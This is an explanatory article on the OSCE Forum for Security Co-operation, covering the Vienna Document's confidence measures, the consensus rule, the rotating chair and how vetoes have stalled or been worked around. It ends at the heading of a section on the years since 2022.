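# The OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation and its politically binding military confidence measures

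## What is the Forum for Security Co-operation, and what is in its care?

The Forum for Security Co-operation is where 57 states negotiate and review the rules for showing one another what their armed forces are doing. It meets in Vienna and belongs to the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe (OSCE), which brings together the United States, Canada, all of Europe and the former Soviet republics as far as Central Asia. Because no treaty founded the OSCE, its countries are called "participating States" rather than members. The OSCE grew out of a series of Cold War meetings, the Conference on Security and Co-operation in Europe (CSCE), and kept that name until the end of 1994. Besides military matters, the OSCE also works on human rights, elections, national minorities and economic co-operation.

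In *Assessing the OSCE Toolbox*, a study for the European Leadership Network, Glod (2025) counts the Forum among the last places where adversaries in Europe talk about military matters. Glod also writes that Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2014 and its full-scale war from 2022 have left many of the OSCE's military tools ineffective.

### What a confidence measure does

Those tools are mostly confidence- and security-building measures ("confidence measures"). These are agreed exchanges of information, notifications, visits or limits that help a state show that its military activity is not preparation for attack.

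Suppose a government plans to assemble 14,000 soldiers for an autumn exercise near a border. To the neighbours, the first days may look much like the start of an invasion. The CSCE's *Document of the Negotiations on Confidence- and Security-Building Measures*, adopted in 1990 and better known as the Vienna Document, requires the government to notify every other participating State in writing at least 42 days beforehand. The notice gives the purpose of the exercise, its dates, the level of command, the troops from each country and the numbers of tanks, artillery pieces and helicopters. If the exercise is large enough, the other states may also send observers. Once the exercise begins, the neighbours can compare what they see with the notice.

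Advance notice does not stop an attack, but when ordinary exercises are announced six weeks ahead, a large unannounced movement stands out. Under the 1990 rules, a state worried by unusual and unscheduled activity may also ask for an explanation, and the other state must reply within 48 hours. If the reply does not satisfy the first state, it may call a meeting with the other government or with all participating States.

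The design has had gaps from the start. In 1990 an ordinary land exercise with fewer than 13,000 troops and fewer than 300 tanks required no notice. An exercise called without warning to the troops involved requires notice only when it begins.

### From Helsinki to Vienna, 1975 to 1990

The idea of military confidence-building entered East–West diplomacy with the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, which contains a *Document on confidence-building measures and certain aspects of security and disarmament*. States agreed to announce manoeuvres of more than 25,000 troops three weeks ahead, and each host decided whether to invite observers. The Stockholm Document of 1986 lowered the threshold to 13,000 troops or 300 tanks, doubled the notice to 42 days and required hosts to invite observers. It also introduced on-site inspection, after the Soviet Union dropped its resistance late that summer. Negotiators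 met again in Vienna from March 1989 and finished the first Vienna Document on 17 November 1990. It kept the Stockholm measures and added a yearly exchange of data on forces and budgets, the 48-hour procedure, visits to air bases and a yearly meeting on how states were carrying out the measures.

### Why the 1992 summit created the Forum

The Vienna Document is older than the Forum for Security Co-operation, which is now responsible for it. When the first version appeared, 34 states took part in the CSCE. By September 1992, after the Soviet Union had broken up and while Yugoslavia was breaking up, there were 52, and several were at war. The heads of state who met in Helsinki in July 1992 acknowledged that they faced warfare in the region for the first time in decades.

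The leaders had also committed themselves, in the Charter of Paris of November 1990, to new arms control negotiations open to every participating State. Until then the most demanding talks, on the treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), had included only the members of NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and not neutral countries such as Austria and Sweden. In the CSCE's *Helsinki Document 1992* the leaders set up a single Forum to start a new negotiation on arms control, disarmament and confidence measures, hold regular consultations on security, and reduce the risk of conflict. It opened in Vienna on 22 September 1992. Austria's defence minister, Werner Fasslabend, told the first meeting that all participating States would from then on be equal partners in security negotiations, as Simonet (2022) recounts in *The OSCE Forum for Security Co-operation (FSC)*, a history written for the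 Forum's thirtieth anniversary.

The summit also gave the Forum a 14-item work list, the Programme for Immediate Action. Six items concerned negotiations, including further development of the Vienna Document, measures for particular regions and a worldwide exchange of military data. Six concerned dialogue and co-operation: openness about future force plans, the conversion of defence industries, non-proliferation, contacts between armed forces, regional security problems and a code of conduct. The last two, on conflict prevention techniques and practical help with verification, went to the Conflict Prevention Centre, a small office that the Charter of Paris had created.

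Delegations completed much of this work in little more than two years. In November 1993 they agreed a programme of military contacts, principles for arms transfers and a catalogue of measures for calming local crises. A year later they adopted a new Vienna Document, the worldwide data exchange, principles on non-proliferation and the code of conduct. The Programme had called for openness about each state's intentions "in the medium to long term" on the size, structure, training and equipment of its forces, and the defence planning section of the CSCE's *Vienna Document 1994* repeats those words almost unchanged.

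The first item in the Programme was "harmonization", which meant bringing the duties of the CFE parties and those of all other states closer together. Simonet's list of results includes no document on this subject, and the treaties and the Vienna Document continued as separate systems.

The Forum originally consisted of two committees. The Special Committee negotiated and, in a second format, discussed wider proposals on security, while the Consultative Committee oversaw the Conflict Prevention Centre. The same delegation usually represented its country in both, on the same premises. Simonet calls the arrangement complicated and confusing, and the participating States seem to have agreed. Ministers abolished the Consultative Committee in Rome in 1993, and on 11 January 1995 the delegations decided to call the Special Committee the Forum.

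### A wider mandate: Budapest and Lisbon

By the end of 1994 the participating States had concluded that the Programme no longer fitted the security problems they faced. At the Budapest summit in December they told the Forum to draw up a framework for future arms control and to address specific regional problems, above all stability in South-Eastern Europe. The Forum was to report back within two years. The OSCE's *History and mandate* describes this as a considerable enlargement of the Forum's responsibilities.

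The Forum adopted two decisions on 1 December 1996, and the Lisbon summit included them in its final document days later. The first, the Framework for Arms Control, set out four principles for any future agreement: sufficiency (no larger forces than security requires), transparency through exchanges of information, verification, and limits on forces. It also introduced a phrase that OSCE diplomats have used ever since, a "web" of agreements that support one another. The second decision set a new agenda, under which the Forum was to strengthen its existing measures, use them in actual crises, consider helping states that asked for assistance in carrying them out, and think about further standards of conduct. This began the Forum's shift from writing new measures towards maintaining existing ones, which explains much of what it has done since.

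### The instruments

The Forum is mainly responsible for four groups of documents. States consider them all politically binding, meaning that governments accept them as commitments but not as obligations under international law.

- The Vienna Document is the main set of confidence measures, and covers data, notifications, observation, inspection and explanations in a crisis.
- Under the Global Exchange of Military Information, agreed in 1994, states report each year on the major weapons, personnel and command structure of their conventional forces wherever in the world these are, with no limits and no verification attached.
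- The Code of Conduct on Politico-Military Aspects of Security, also of 1994, commits states to democratic control of their armed and security forces and to good faith in arms control; since 2011 the Forum has held a yearly discussion on it.
- The Document on Small Arms and Light Weapons, which ministers welcomed in November 2000, as the OSCE (2011) notes in the addenda to its Handbook, and the Document on Stockpiles of Conventional Ammunition of 2003 deal with the spread and the safe storage of weapons and munitions.

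Unlike the other documents, those on small arms and ammunition deal more with theft, trafficking and accidental explosions than with the fear of a neighbour's army. Much of the work under them is practical assistance. Glod singles out the handbooks and best practice guides on small arms as internationally recognised.

States have reissued the Vienna Document four times since 1990, on 4 March 1992, 28 November 1994, 16 November 1999 and 30 November 2011. Each version incorporated the one before it, so a reader needs only the latest. The *Vienna Document 1992* lowered the threshold for notice to 9,000 troops or 250 tanks and added technical data on each type of major weapon, including photographs from the side, top and front. The 1994 text added a section on defence planning, and the 1999 text added a chapter on regional measures. The 2011 text, which has twelve chapters, is still current.

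| Chapter | What states undertake |
|---|---|
| I. Annual exchange of military information | Report the organisation, manpower and major weapons of their forces every December |
| II. Defence planning | Explain defence policy, force plans and budgets |
| III. Risk reduction | Explain unusual military activity on request; report hazardous incidents |
| IV. Contacts | Open air bases to visitors; exchange officers; show new types of weapon |
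| V. Prior notification | Announce large exercises and troop concentrations 42 days ahead |
| VI. Observation | Invite observers to exercises above a higher threshold |
| VII. Annual calendars | List the coming year's notifiable exercises |
| VIII. Constraining provisions | Limit how often they hold the very largest exercises |
| IX. Compliance and verification | Accept inspections and evaluation visits by other states |
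| X. Regional measures | Consider additional measures with neighbours |
| XI. Annual implementation assessment meeting | Discuss once a year how all of this is working |
| XII. Final provisions | Settle how the text takes effect and how states update it |

Most of these chapters apply only in a defined zone that covers Europe, the Caucasus and Central Asia but not North America or Russia east of the Urals. The rules for exercises therefore apply to an American division in Germany but not to one in Texas. The defence planning chapter is an exception and covers all of a state's forces. The Global Exchange also extends beyond the zone, but it is not backed by inspections.

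### Custodian, not inspector

Diplomats sometimes call the Forum the custodian of these documents, which is accurate if the term is used carefully. Delegations negotiate the measures in the Forum by consensus and amend them there, either in a full reissue or through a "VD PLUS" decision, which changes or adds to the Vienna Document between reissues. States also use the Forum to raise questions about each other's conduct, and once a year they review the whole system at the Annual Implementation Assessment Meeting.

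The states do everything else themselves. A government that plans an exercise notifies all the others directly. A government that doubts a neighbour's figures sends its own officers to check, and the neighbour receives them. The number of such evaluation visits a state must accept depends on the number of military units it reports. The Forum has no inspectors, and no official in Vienna rules on whether a state has kept its word. The *Helsinki Document 1992* encouraged states to train together and to join one another's inspection teams, but the teams remained national.

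The Conflict Prevention Centre, now part of the OSCE Secretariat, supports the exchange of notifications and data but does not direct it. It runs the Communications Network, the encrypted computer system that governments use for these exchanges. The 1990 rules gave the Centre a modest role in a crisis. It kept the list of contact points for dangerous incidents, served as the venue for any meeting of all participating States, and offered a room for talks between two governments that could not agree on a place.

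### The Permanent Council and the treaty bodies

The OSCE has a second regular decision-making body, the Permanent Council, where the same 57 states deal with general political questions, including field missions, elections, human rights and current conflicts. Neither body has authority over the other. Dividing responsibilities between them has caused problems for decades, since a military crisis is also a political one. Wilhelm Höynck, the OSCE's first Secretary General, complained in 1996 that the division was artificial and caused delays. When a conflict broke out, the Council had no authority over the procedure for unusual military activities, which belonged to the Forum.

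In 2001 some delegations proposed putting the Forum under the Council. Ukraine's delegation doubted that the Council had the standing to give the Forum orders, and asked whether delegations would still have military experts afterwards. Ministers meeting in Bucharest that December let the Forum keep its autonomy and its power to decide, and asked it to advise the Council on military questions, on request or on its own initiative. Simonet shows, though, that much of the discussion of current security had by then moved to the Council. The agreed measures clearly stayed with the Forum.

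Two other bodies in Vienna are easy to confuse with the Forum. The Joint Consultative Group belongs to the CFE treaty of 1990, which capped the parties' tanks, artillery, armoured vehicles, combat aircraft and attack helicopters. The Open Skies Consultative Commission belongs to the Open Skies Treaty of 1992, which lets the parties fly unarmed observation aircraft over one another's territory. Both treaties legally bind the states that ratified them, and only those states make decisions in the two bodies. The Forum's founders expected it to share some meeting services with these bodies, but not authority.

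*Recent Developments in the Field of Arms Control and Confidence- and Security-Building* (Von Arx, 2012) treats the two treaties and the Vienna Document as complementary parts of one system. For some years they worked that way, with the CFE treaty limiting forces while the Vienna Document made the armies of a larger group of states more transparent. Russia has since left both treaties. No decision by the Forum could have prevented this, because it cannot amend either treaty or hold a party to it.

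## How does the Forum reach a decision?

The Forum has full authority over its own documents, but it can adopt a text only if none of the 57 participating States objects. There is no vote, and large states carry no extra weight, so Liechtenstein can block a text as easily as the United States can.

### What counts as consensus

The OSCE's *Rules of Procedure of the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe* (2006) define consensus as "the absence of any objection expressed by a participating State". A government that dislikes a text, or has no opinion on it, can therefore let it pass by staying silent. The definition comes from the rules that governed the Helsinki talks from 1973. Under those rules, a representative had to present an objection as an obstacle to the decision, so criticism alone did not block it.

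Under the 2006 rules, a delegation's absence does not count as an objection, so a state cannot block a decision by staying away from the meeting.

The chair may also suggest a "silence procedure", in which a text is adopted unless any state objects in writing or proposes an amendment by a set deadline. The procedure cannot be used if anyone at the meeting opposes it. If the text is adopted, the decision dates from the moment the deadline expired.

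A decision needs no further approval and takes effect on the day it is adopted, unless its text sets another date. Only the Forum, or the ministers and heads of state above it, can later amend or overrule a decision. All of them decide by consensus, so any state can keep an existing rule in place by objecting to changes.

The rules keep three CSCE provisions from 1992 in force alongside the general principle of consensus. The best known, in the Prague Document, allows ministers and senior officials, but not the Forum, to take political steps against a state without its consent when it is in clear and gross breach of its commitments.

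### From draft to decision

In December 2021 the Forum adopted a new guide to storing, guarding and destroying portable anti-aircraft missiles, which attract thieves and terrorists because one person can carry them. It replaced a guide from 2006. The United States wrote the draft, whose document number dates from 2020, so the Forum took at least a year to adopt it.

Any state, group of states, or the chair may table a proposal. The proposal goes in writing to the chair, who circulates it to all the other states as soon as possible. Before a draft is put up for adoption, the chair must make sure that all states have had a chance to discuss it, normally in a working group.

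The Forum has two main working groups and a Communications Group, which deals with the computer network. Under the OSCE's *Decision No. 1/00* (2000), Working Group A follows how states carry out their existing commitments. It prepares the yearly review meeting and must spend at least one session a month on implementation. Working Group B looks at future risks to military security and how to meet them. In practice the two groups' work overlaps because, as Simonet notes, it is often hard to tell whether a proposal improves an existing measure or creates a new one. Delegations have presented their ideas for modernising the Vienna Document in Group A, although further development is formally Group B's task.

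Neither group can adopt anything. They keep no official records and usually work without interpreters, which makes it easier for a delegate to try out a concession. The plenary has interpretation in six languages and publishes a journal of its decisions, but it is normally closed to the press and public.

Volunteer co-ordinators do much of the persuading. Since June 1993, chairs have appointed them from the national delegations to handle particular subjects, which they often know better than the chair does. On the largest projects, the co-ordinator runs the negotiation. *The Forum for Security Co-operation* (Kurz, 2003) gives the 1999 revision of the Vienna Document and the 2000 small arms document as examples.

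Latvia had a similar role for the missile guide, as chair of an "Informal Group of Friends" on small arms and ammunition. Germany, the United Kingdom, Russia, Switzerland and OSCE field offices reviewed the American draft and sent recommendations, according to the guide's front pages (OSCE, 2021). The final version is dated 9 December 2021, the day the group of friends held its last meeting of the year.

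Six days later the text went to the plenary, which meets on Wednesdays in the Neuer Saal of the Hofburg palace. The official journal, the OSCE's *996th Plenary Meeting of the Forum* (2021), shows that the meeting ran from 11 a.m. to 1.35 p.m. and had much other business. It opened with speeches by an Austrian defence official and the OSCE Secretary General. In the general statements that followed, the United States, Britain and Canada raised Russia's military build-up near Ukraine, which Russia would invade ten weeks later. Russia replied that it did not rule out "a new spiral of confrontation in Europe". The British delegate said the United Kingdom hoped to see three guides adopted later that day, which suggests that nobody took the outcome for granted. The chair then put the missile guide to the meeting, followed by two more on ammunition and small arms. Nobody objected, and all three were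 adopted.

So the procedure could still produce agreement between states close to open confrontation. But the guides only recommend good practice, and Russian experts had helped write them.

### Interpretative statements

Russia joined the consensus on all three guides and attached a statement to each. The rules allow any delegation to register a formal reservation or an interpretative statement, which gives its own reading of a decision. The delegation submits either one in writing, and the Secretariat publishes it with the decision. Neither changes the text of the decision, and the rules do not oblige other states to accept the delegation's reading.

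In a statement attached to the OSCE's *Decision No. 9/21* (2021), Russia welcomed the small arms guide and added that its implementation "will be of a voluntary nature". Russia's statements on the missile and ammunition guides are identical except for the titles. Earlier that year, Russia had also attached a statement to another guide, the subject of the OSCE's *Forum for Security Co-operation Decision No. 4/21*.

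Under the rules of procedure, a text adopted by consensus is either politically binding or an expression of the agreed views of all states, but the rules include no test for telling which. Russia attached the three December statements even though the decisions already referred to encouraging "voluntary implementation" and Latvia told the same meeting that the guides were not binding. With them, Russia made sure that nobody could later hold it to the guides as commitments. The other delegations lost nothing by this, since they understood the guides in the same way.

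Interpretative statements carry more risk when a text is meant to be binding. The rules do not limit the content of a statement, so two governments could in principle join the same consensus with contradictory readings of the text. The public could at least see the disagreement, because the statements appear with the decision.

It is also somewhat unclear when a delegation must make an interpretative statement. When ministers adopted the rules in November 2006, Ukraine attached an interpretative statement on this point. In Ukraine's view, a delegation must deliver its statement orally at the meeting that adopts the decision or, after a silence procedure, at the first meeting following the deadline, and may not add one after the Secretariat has circulated the final text. The rules' paragraph on interpretative statements contains no such time limit, so the limit rests on past practice and on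 Ukraine's account of it.

### A chair that nobody elects

The chair rotates among the states in French alphabetical order. A state may waive its turn, but no other state can take it away.

In 1992 the chair changed every week, and from 1995 every month. By 2001 many delegations thought a month was too short. Proposals made in the security dialogue, the part of the plenary reserved for broader discussion, often had no proper follow-up, and each new chair had to start again. From 1 February 2002 the Forum extended the term to about four months, from the end of one recess to the end of the next. Turkey, which chaired that spring, reported a considerable workload but better follow-up. Kurz also thought the change had proved worthwhile within its first year. Two OSCE Secretaries General, Thomas Greminger in 2020 and Helga Schmid in 2022, suggested extending the term to six months.

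Longer terms would mean a longer wait between turns in the chair. With 57 states and three terms a year, a country's turn comes about every 19 years, and with six-month terms it would come only every 28 years or more. Turkey, for example, held the chair in 2002 and not again until the beginning of 2020. Hardly any delegation will have a diplomat who has done the job before, so the chair relies on the co-ordinators, a support unit in the Conflict Prevention Centre and the "troika".

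The troika consists of the previous, present and next chairs, who meet weekly to go over the agenda. Its membership, like the chair, rotates automatically in alphabetical order. In the autumn of 2021, a year after Armenia and Azerbaijan had fought a war, both were in the troika while Austria held the chair between them. At the December plenary, Armenia asked whether Azerbaijan was capable of leading the Forum. Austria handed the chair to Azerbaijan at the end of that meeting, and Armenia could not prevent this because the handover required no decision. Belarus took the chair next, in the spring of 2022, during the first months of Russia's full-scale war against Ukraine.

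A single objection can leave the OSCE as a whole without a chair, because ministers or heads of state must designate by consensus the country that leads the organisation for a year and chairs the Permanent Council. This cannot happen in the Forum as long as states accept that its chair rotates in alphabetical order.

| | Forum for Security Co-operation | Permanent Council |
|---|---|---|
| Who chairs | The next state in French alphabetical order | The state that ministers or leaders have designated, as a rule two years ahead |
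| Length of term | About four months | One calendar year |
| If a state disputes an agenda item | The meeting has to agree the agenda | The chair decides, except on standing items |
| How decisions pass | Consensus | Consensus |

A chair can do a good deal alone during its term. It chooses the themes and guest speakers for the security dialogues (about 21 a year) and chairs both working groups. It can propose its own drafts and suspend a meeting. It also judges when a draft that states have discussed is ready for the plenary. It may issue statements in its own name without asking anyone, but these do not count as OSCE documents and commit nobody.

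The chair drafts the agenda and discusses it with the troika, but the Forum must agree it at the start of every meeting, so a single delegation can hold up the day's business. The rules offer some protection by requiring every agenda to include standing items, such as "any other business", under which a state may raise any subject. During a meeting, the chair also needs the consent of those present to close the list of speakers or change the order of items.

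### Amending the Vienna Document between reissues

The Forum can change the Vienna Document by an ordinary decision, but until 2010 it had no settled way of incorporating such decisions into the text. The 1999 version remained the standard edition for more than a decade while later decisions accumulated separately. The OSCE's *Decision No. 1/10* (2010), adopted on 19 May, created the VD PLUS procedure to solve this problem.

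Suppose states agree to lower the troop level at which they must announce an exercise from 9,000 to 6,000. Their decision, labelled "VD PLUS", should contain the exact new wording of the relevant Vienna Document paragraph. The new wording replaces the old on the day of adoption, unless the decision sets another date. The Conflict Prevention Centre adds it to a list of all valid VD PLUS provisions, and the Forum includes it in the printed text when it next reissues the Vienna Document. States can therefore make a small change they agree on without waiting for a complete revision or for agreement on larger changes.

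The same decision requires the Forum to hold a special meeting at least once every five calendar years to reissue the Vienna Document. The first was due by 2011. After each meeting, the Secretariat has a month to publish the new edition, labelled with the year. The OSCE's *Forum for Security Co-operation Decision No. 12/10* then added this procedure to Chapter XII of the document itself.

The first cycle produced the Vienna Document 2011 on time, though Simonet calls that update "cosmetic". The special meetings of November 2016 and October 2021 ended without consensus. The United States told the December 2021 plenary that one participating State, which it did not name, had "again" blocked the reissue.

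The five-year rule requires states to meet, but Decision 1/10 provides no fallback if they fail to agree. VD PLUS decisions adopted since 2011 are still in force, but they have to be read alongside the 2011 edition to establish the current rules. In 2020 the co-ordinator for the Vienna Document compiled the 2011 text, the later decisions and every pending proposal into a compendium for this purpose.

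### Beside the Permanent Council

The Forum's decisions do not pass through the Permanent Council, though several governments have thought they should. A plan discussed in 2001 would have given the Council three committees, for human rights, economic and environmental matters, and military affairs. The Forum would have become the military committee and lost its power to make decisions.

In June 2001 one delegation argued for change because the Forum, though it did much good work, had become too detached from the main issues before the OSCE. Opponents feared that reducing the Forum to a committee would push military questions further to the margins. The compromise ministers reached in Bucharest that December also let each body's chair attend the other's troika meetings when their business overlapped. Ministers did not adopt a proposal that the country chairing the OSCE also chair the Forum.

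Kurz considered the Forum's autonomy "rather theoretical" because the same delegations served both the Forum and the Council. Only Russia kept a separate delegation in Vienna for military questions. The point is fair, since ambassadors represent the same government in both bodies, but it is less convincing on procedure. The Forum has its own chair and agenda, and the Council can neither overrule its decisions nor hold them back for approval.

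The question returned in 2005, when a Panel of Eminent Persons, appointed to suggest reforms of the OSCE, again recommended three committees under the Council. The panel was divided on the Forum. Some members wanted to turn it into the new Security Committee, while others wanted it to keep its status and its 1992 mandate with an updated agenda. Slovenia, which led the OSCE that year, openly asked whether the Forum should continue to exist. In December 2006, ministers meeting in Brussels created the Security Committee but confined it to the non-military and political aspects of security, and left the Forum unchanged. The consensus rule favoured this outcome, because any state could block a decision to subordinate or abolish the Forum.

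The two bodies now co-ordinate mainly through joint meetings, normally two or three a year, with both chairs presiding. The OSCE credits Spain, which led the organisation in 2007, with making them regular. Some are planned discussions of subjects such as hybrid threats or the future of arms control. Others respond to a crisis, as in 2014, when states used the Vienna Document's risk reduction procedure over Ukraine. The rules allow either body to adopt its own decisions at a joint meeting. Successive Secretaries General have urged the two to adopt joint decisions where their mandates overlap, for instance on documents for ministers, but Simonet wrote in 2022 that they had never done so.

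## What has consensus made possible, and what has it blocked?

The Forum adopted 25 decisions and other documents in 1995 and 21 in 2011, but only one in 2022 by October, when Simonet published the anniversary study. All of these texts required every participating State's agreement, so the consensus rule cannot by itself explain the fall. Relations between the states worsened, which under consensus soon affects what they can adopt.

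### Counting decisions

The table's totals up to 2011 are Simonet's. Later totals come from the OSCE's *Index of Decisions (Nos. 1/95-2/22) and Other Documents Adopted by the Forum* (2023) and include only numbered decisions.

| Year | Total | Main business |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 25 | Setting up the Forum's working methods; first data formats |
| 1996 | 17 | Framework for Arms Control and new agenda |
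| 2002 | 18 | Communications Network, small arms, terrorism |
| 2010 | 17 | First VD PLUS decisions |
| 2011 | 21 | Reissue of the Vienna Document |
| 2013–2021 | 8 or 9 a year | Mostly dates and agendas |
| 2022 | 2 | An ammunition guide; electronic data exchange |

The drop in decisions is steepest for the Vienna Document. Simonet counts 33 substantive decisions on it between 1995 and 2011, four VD PLUS decisions in 2012 and 2013, and none in the next nine years. The last four were modest. One concerned advance notice of major military activities, another set the length of visits to air bases, a third made changes needed when Mongolia joined the OSCE, and a fourth updated the title of a United Nations reporting system.

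The most recent of the four dates from 17 July 2013, seven months before Russia moved into Crimea, so the war in Ukraine did not start the standstill, though it has surely prolonged it. Simonet partly blames the dispute over the CFE treaty, which Russia stopped applying in December 2007. Governments soon tied progress on the Vienna Document to that dispute.

The OSCE website has no total for Forum decisions since 2022 because its *Index of Forum for Security Co-operation decisions (Nos. 1/95-2/22)* still stops at December 2022.

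These totals give a changed date the same weight as the whole Vienna Document 1999. Seven of the 1995 decisions set dates or timetables for meetings, and another instructed the Conflict Prevention Centre to answer a letter from a research institute in Stockholm. Of the eight decisions in 2019, five set dates or agendas, one forwarded drafts to the ministers, and two concerned the running of the data exchanges. The totals also leave out every proposal that failed, and they do not show whether states kept the rules they already had.

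Simonet's conclusion that the Forum adopted nothing of substance after 2014, apart from four practical guides in 2021, seems a little harsh. In 2016 the Forum allowed the publication of data on small arms, arms transfers and landmines, and opened its assistance projects to partner countries outside the OSCE. In 2018 it adopted a guide on making small arms unusable. However, states stopped agreeing to reveal more about their own armies to one another.

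One innocent explanation is that the Forum had finished its work, which is plausible for small arms but does not fit the Vienna Document. Simonet notes that by 2012 the Forum had regulated most of the subjects on which agreement was possible. But in December 2021, 46 of the 57 states issued a joint statement calling for further talks on updating the Vienna Document.

### What states have done by agreement

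In September 2004 Ukraine asked the Forum for help with 16,200 tons of mélange, a highly toxic chemical used in missile fuel and left on its territory after the Cold War. The document on ammunition stockpiles, which the Forum had adopted ten months earlier, allows any state to make such a request. Donor governments paid for the work, and the OSCE chose two large Russian chemical companies to do it. Trains carried the mélange to Russia for disposal, and the last of it left Ukraine in March 2014, the month Russia annexed Crimea.

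At the time, this was the largest donor-funded project the OSCE had ever run. By 2016, OSCE projects together had destroyed more than 50,000 small arms and 18,000 tonnes of ammunition and had made 95 storage sites safer. Agreement on such projects was fairly easy because every state gains when old rocket fuel is destroyed, and none has to reveal anything about its combat units.

Military crises are a harder test. On 6 April 1999, two weeks into NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, Belarus used the Vienna Document to demand explanations from seven governments, including the United States, Britain and France. They answered by 9 April. When Belarus raised the matter again at a joint meeting of the Forum and the Permanent Council, the American and French delegations replied. In 2008 Russia and Georgia invoked the same procedure against each other after an incident involving a drone over Abkhazia.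 In 2014 states invoked it 18 times over Ukraine.

None of this prevented or ended a war, but it lends some support to the claim that states treat a text as their own when nobody has forced it on them. Belarus could question NATO countries under a rule those countries had accepted, so they could hardly dismiss it as someone else's.

Supporters of consensus also argue that no government will let others outvote it on its own security. If the 46 states of December 2021 had been able to adopt a new Vienna Document by majority vote, the rest would have faced demands for information that they had not agreed to give. The Forum has no inspectors or penalties to enforce such demands, so those states could have carried on under the old text. The 46 can already share more information with one another without anyone's permission, and some states voluntarily brief the plenary on their exercises. A majority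 vote would have given the 46 a useful common standard for judging the others, but it would not have made those states provide the missing data.

### What one state can stop

The need for consensus can block even a commemorative text. In 2017 Austria, as chair of the OSCE, and Serbia, as chair of the Forum, drafted a ministerial declaration for the Forum's 25th anniversary, but it did not reach consensus.

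More serious failures had begun earlier, in Dublin in 2012, when the OSCE's ministers for the first time adopted no decision on military matters. The same happened in 2020 and in 2021, when the Forum's chairs had worked on four drafts for the ministers.

A government can also use its veto to make others negotiate with it repeatedly. Friesendorf and Kartsonaki describe how states in 2023 extended the terms of the OSCE's four top officials only until September 2024. Russia agreed to prolong the OSCE mission in Moldova for just six months, as it had done in December 2022. Short extensions give a government more frequent chances to ask for something in return for its consent.

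Each state has the same kind of leverage over the OSCE's regular budget, which funds the whole organisation and which the Permanent Council adopts by consensus. After 2021 the states could not agree on one. *Consensus or Collapse?* (Kantaria 2026), a policy brief for the Stimson Center, describes how the OSCE ran on "provisional twelfths", emergency budgets that each covered one month. This made long-term planning difficult and put core functions at risk.

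The five-year budget deadlock ended on 19 March 2026, when all 57 states approved the 2026 budget. Switzerland's foreign minister, Ignazio Cassis, who led the OSCE that year, called this a sign of "a shared willingness to find compromise", according to Gradski's *OSCE reaches consensus on 2026 budget after five years of deadlock*. The states agreed more easily on the 2027 budget, reaching consensus on 27 November 2026 (OSCE, 2026).

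Russia's envoy, Dmitry Polyansky, said Russia had joined the consensus on the OSCE's 2027 budget because the drafters took account of its comments, according to *Полянский заявил, что постоянный совет ОБСЕ принял бюджет в 123,2 млн евро*, a report by the Russian state broadcaster Vesti (Мамров, 2026). The budget is €123.2 million, only 0.1% more than in 2026. Spending on the OSCE's human rights institutions, whose political work and budget discipline Moscow criticises, will stay at the 2026 level. This is Russia's version, but it shows how a state can use its consent to a budget to restrain parts of the organisation that it dislikes.

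The *Skopje Declaration*, a civil society appeal issued ahead of the fiftieth anniversary of the Helsinki accords, makes the bluntest case against consensus, arguing that it lets abusers paralyse the OSCE in the crises when people need it most. Kantaria agrees with much of this and regards consensus budgeting as a structural weakness that could cause the same deadlock again. Yet the OSCE passed two budgets within nine months under the same rule. Any state can block a budget, but whether it does depends on what it wants and what the others will offer.

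Kantaria recommends more flexible procedures and more voluntary funding, which the OSCE would be free to spend as it chooses. The mélange project shows that donors' money can achieve a lot without a budget decision. But if donors controlled how their money was spent, the governments that pay would gain influence at the expense of those that do not.

### Ways round a veto

The Forum's chair can sometimes work around a lack of consensus. After the drone incident of April 2008, Finland, which was leading the OSCE, asked the Forum for expert advice, but states could not agree to forward the request. Estonia, which held the Forum's chair, did not need consensus to choose topics for the security dialogues, so it devoted four of them to the incident. In June, before Russia and Georgia went to war that August, Estonia sent Finland a letter in its own name with an account of the discussions and a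 few recommendations.

Meeting in Hamburg in 2016, the ministers were more ambitious and pledged to work for a revival of arms control. On 20 February 2017 the states set up an informal working group for a "Structured Dialogue" on security risks. It was open to all of them and meant for subjects that were difficult to handle in formal bodies such as the Forum. Three years earlier, Ukraine and the European Union had wanted the Forum itself to host a debate of this kind. Simonet considers the Structured Dialogue a good place for detailed discussion and new ideas, but also a tacit admission that the Forum was not up to the task.

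The hope was that the Forum would turn some of these ideas into rules, but Thomas Greminger, the OSCE's Secretary General from 2017 to 2020, later wrote that this never happened. The reason seems fairly clear, since states had always been free to talk in the Forum, but adopting any proposal from the Structured Dialogue still required the consent of the same 57 delegations. The talks continued after the invasion, and the agenda of the OSCE's *1062nd Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* includes a report on the working group's activities in 2022 and 2023.

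The OSCE has one real exception to consensus, the Prague Document's rule on gross breaches, which diplomats call "consensus minus one". Senior officials used it to suspend Yugoslavia on 8 July 1992, during the war in Bosnia, and decided on 13 December to keep the suspension in force, as a footnote in IFSH's *OSCE-Yearbook 1995/1996* (1997) records. Yugoslavia stayed out for more than eight years. Its president signed the main CSCE and OSCE documents at a ministerial meeting in Vienna in November 2000, according to the OSCE.

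When NATO began bombing Yugoslavia in 1999, the government in Belgrade had no seat in the Forum from which to demand explanations, and Belarus asked for them instead. Kantaria warns against suspending states because the OSCE would then lose its value as a place where opponents talk.

The rule is also of little use against a state with allies in the OSCE, because it sets aside only the accused state's objection and any other state can still block action. Suspending Russia after February 2022 would have required the consent of Belarus, from whose territory Russian troops had entered Ukraine.

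The most dependable way around a veto is to agree on a procedure in advance. In 2002 the Forum adopted a mechanism for reminding states of their commitments, including those to supply information. More than twenty years later the chair still uses it, without any state having to approve it again. The OSCE's *Journal of the 1123rd Plenary Meeting of the Forum for Security Co-operation* (2026), which covers a meeting in late 2025, records it under "any other business" and cites the 2002 decision.

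The crisis procedure in the Vienna Document works in much the same way. On 14 February 2022 Lithuania, with Latvia and Estonia, asked Belarus to explain the large exercise it was holding with Russia and requested a special joint meeting of the Forum and the Permanent Council, which took place two days later. Ukraine obtained another on 18 February. Delegations proposed steps to calm the situation, including more openness about troops, but those steps needed the co-operation of the states concerned, and Russia invaded Ukraine on 24 February.

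The annual review meeting has no such protection, although the Vienna Document requires it. The Forum must adopt new decisions on the dates and agenda each time. It adopted both for the 2022 meeting in autumn 2021, and the meeting opened on 1 March, the sixth day of the invasion, despite numerous requests for a postponement. Changing the dates by then would have required consensus. The same rule worked against the meeting in October 2025, when Finland, then in the chair, reported that there was no consensus on holding one in 2026 at all (OSCE, *1118th Plenary Meeting of the Forum*, 2025).

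### The Forum since February 2022

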